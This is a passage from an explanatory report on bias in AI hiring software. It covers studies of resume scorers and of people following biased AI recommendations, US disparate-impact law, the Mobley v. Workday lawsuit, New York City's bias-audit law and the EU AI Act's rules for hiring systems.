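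The study also reports that Match Score predicted candidates' success better than the language models did. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate chosen at random, Match Score ranks the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with at most 77% for the language models. The study counted candidates as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. But if recruiters saw Match Score when they made those decisions, it helped produce the outcomes it was being tested on. A study by independent researchers, with applicants whom Eightfold's software had not screened, would be much stronger evidence.

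### People tend to follow a biased recommendation

Many employers use software only to advise a person who makes the decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that person corrects the software's bias. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers invented the AI recommendations to control how biased they were.

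The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates for a high-status job.

| AI recommendations | Chance of favouring White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% |
| Always favour non-White candidates | 9% |

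Participants treated the groups about equally without biased advice, but largely adopted the bias of the advice they saw, whichever group it favoured. Even among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the software always recommended non-White candidates. When participants took a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand, some choices shifted by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

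The participants were not necessarily recruiters, and following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, because the four main candidates were about equally good. Recruiters choosing between a strong and a weak candidate would probably resist bad advice more often. But a small bias in scores matters most when candidates are close, so an employer can't assume that a human reviewer will remove it.

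### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies to everyone but excludes a larger share of one group without sufficient justification. Under Title VII, once applicants have shown that a practice has this effect, the employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win if they identify a practice that is equally effective and has less disparate impact, and the employer refused to adopt it.

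Matched-resume tests are relevant to disparate treatment because they rule out qualifications as the reason for a gap in scores. They don't prove a legal claim by themselves, because disparate treatment normally requires intent, and it is less clear how that requirement applies to software that nobody told to consider race.

Selection rates help show whether a scorer has a disparate impact. The invented scorer that penalises career breaks treats men and women with the same resume identically, yet its impact ratio of 0.74 could lead to a claim. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in the test by Gao and colleagues, but its impact ratio of about 0.98 would raise no concern under the four-fifths rule. An employer therefore needs both selection rates and tests of whether the scorer treats the same resume differently depending on the applicant's group.

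An employer that can't show that its scorer finds better candidates will struggle to defend the resulting gap as a business necessity. And if Match Score really were more accurate and more even across groups than a general-purpose language model, applicants could argue that an employer using such a model should have adopted Match Score instead.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

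### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is one of those lawsuits. In 2025, the federal court in Northern California gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to join a collective claim of age discrimination, according to HR Dive. Workday had argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, but Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims. In July 2026, the court refused to let Workday appeal that question before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

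In the ruling of 22 June 2026, the judge let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act go ahead because the applicants had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, describes these as nationwide class-action claims about older job seekers, while Gao and colleagues' summary also mentions Black applicants and women. The court has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

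In the 2025 decision, the judge also thought that applicants to many different employers could rely on the same evidence, however much weight each employer gave to Workday's recommendations, Bloomberg Government reports. The pymetrics results suggest that such evidence should still be broken down by job, since a figure for the whole vendor can hide large gaps in particular positions.

### New York City's bias audits

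New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it resembles a check for disparate impact. The law doesn't require the audit to use matched resumes, and it sets no minimum ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and that its worked example appears to merge the data. An audit of pymetrics that did the same could have reported the ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without showing the positions where the ratio was below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. Webster adds that the law doesn't require proof that a tool can recognise relevant qualifications. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would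 have impact ratios close to 1.

Enforcement has also been weak. The city agency responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the agency published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, so a company that hasn't published a bias audit hasn't necessarily broken it.

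### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems include examining training data for bias, providing for human oversight and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. However, the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that human oversight will do little if reviewers simply follow the software.

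Sources disagree about when these duties begin. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the Act as originally passed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for this kind of software until as late as December 2027. The original date stands unless the postponement became law before it, so employers should rely on the Act's current amended text rather than on summaries written before that date.
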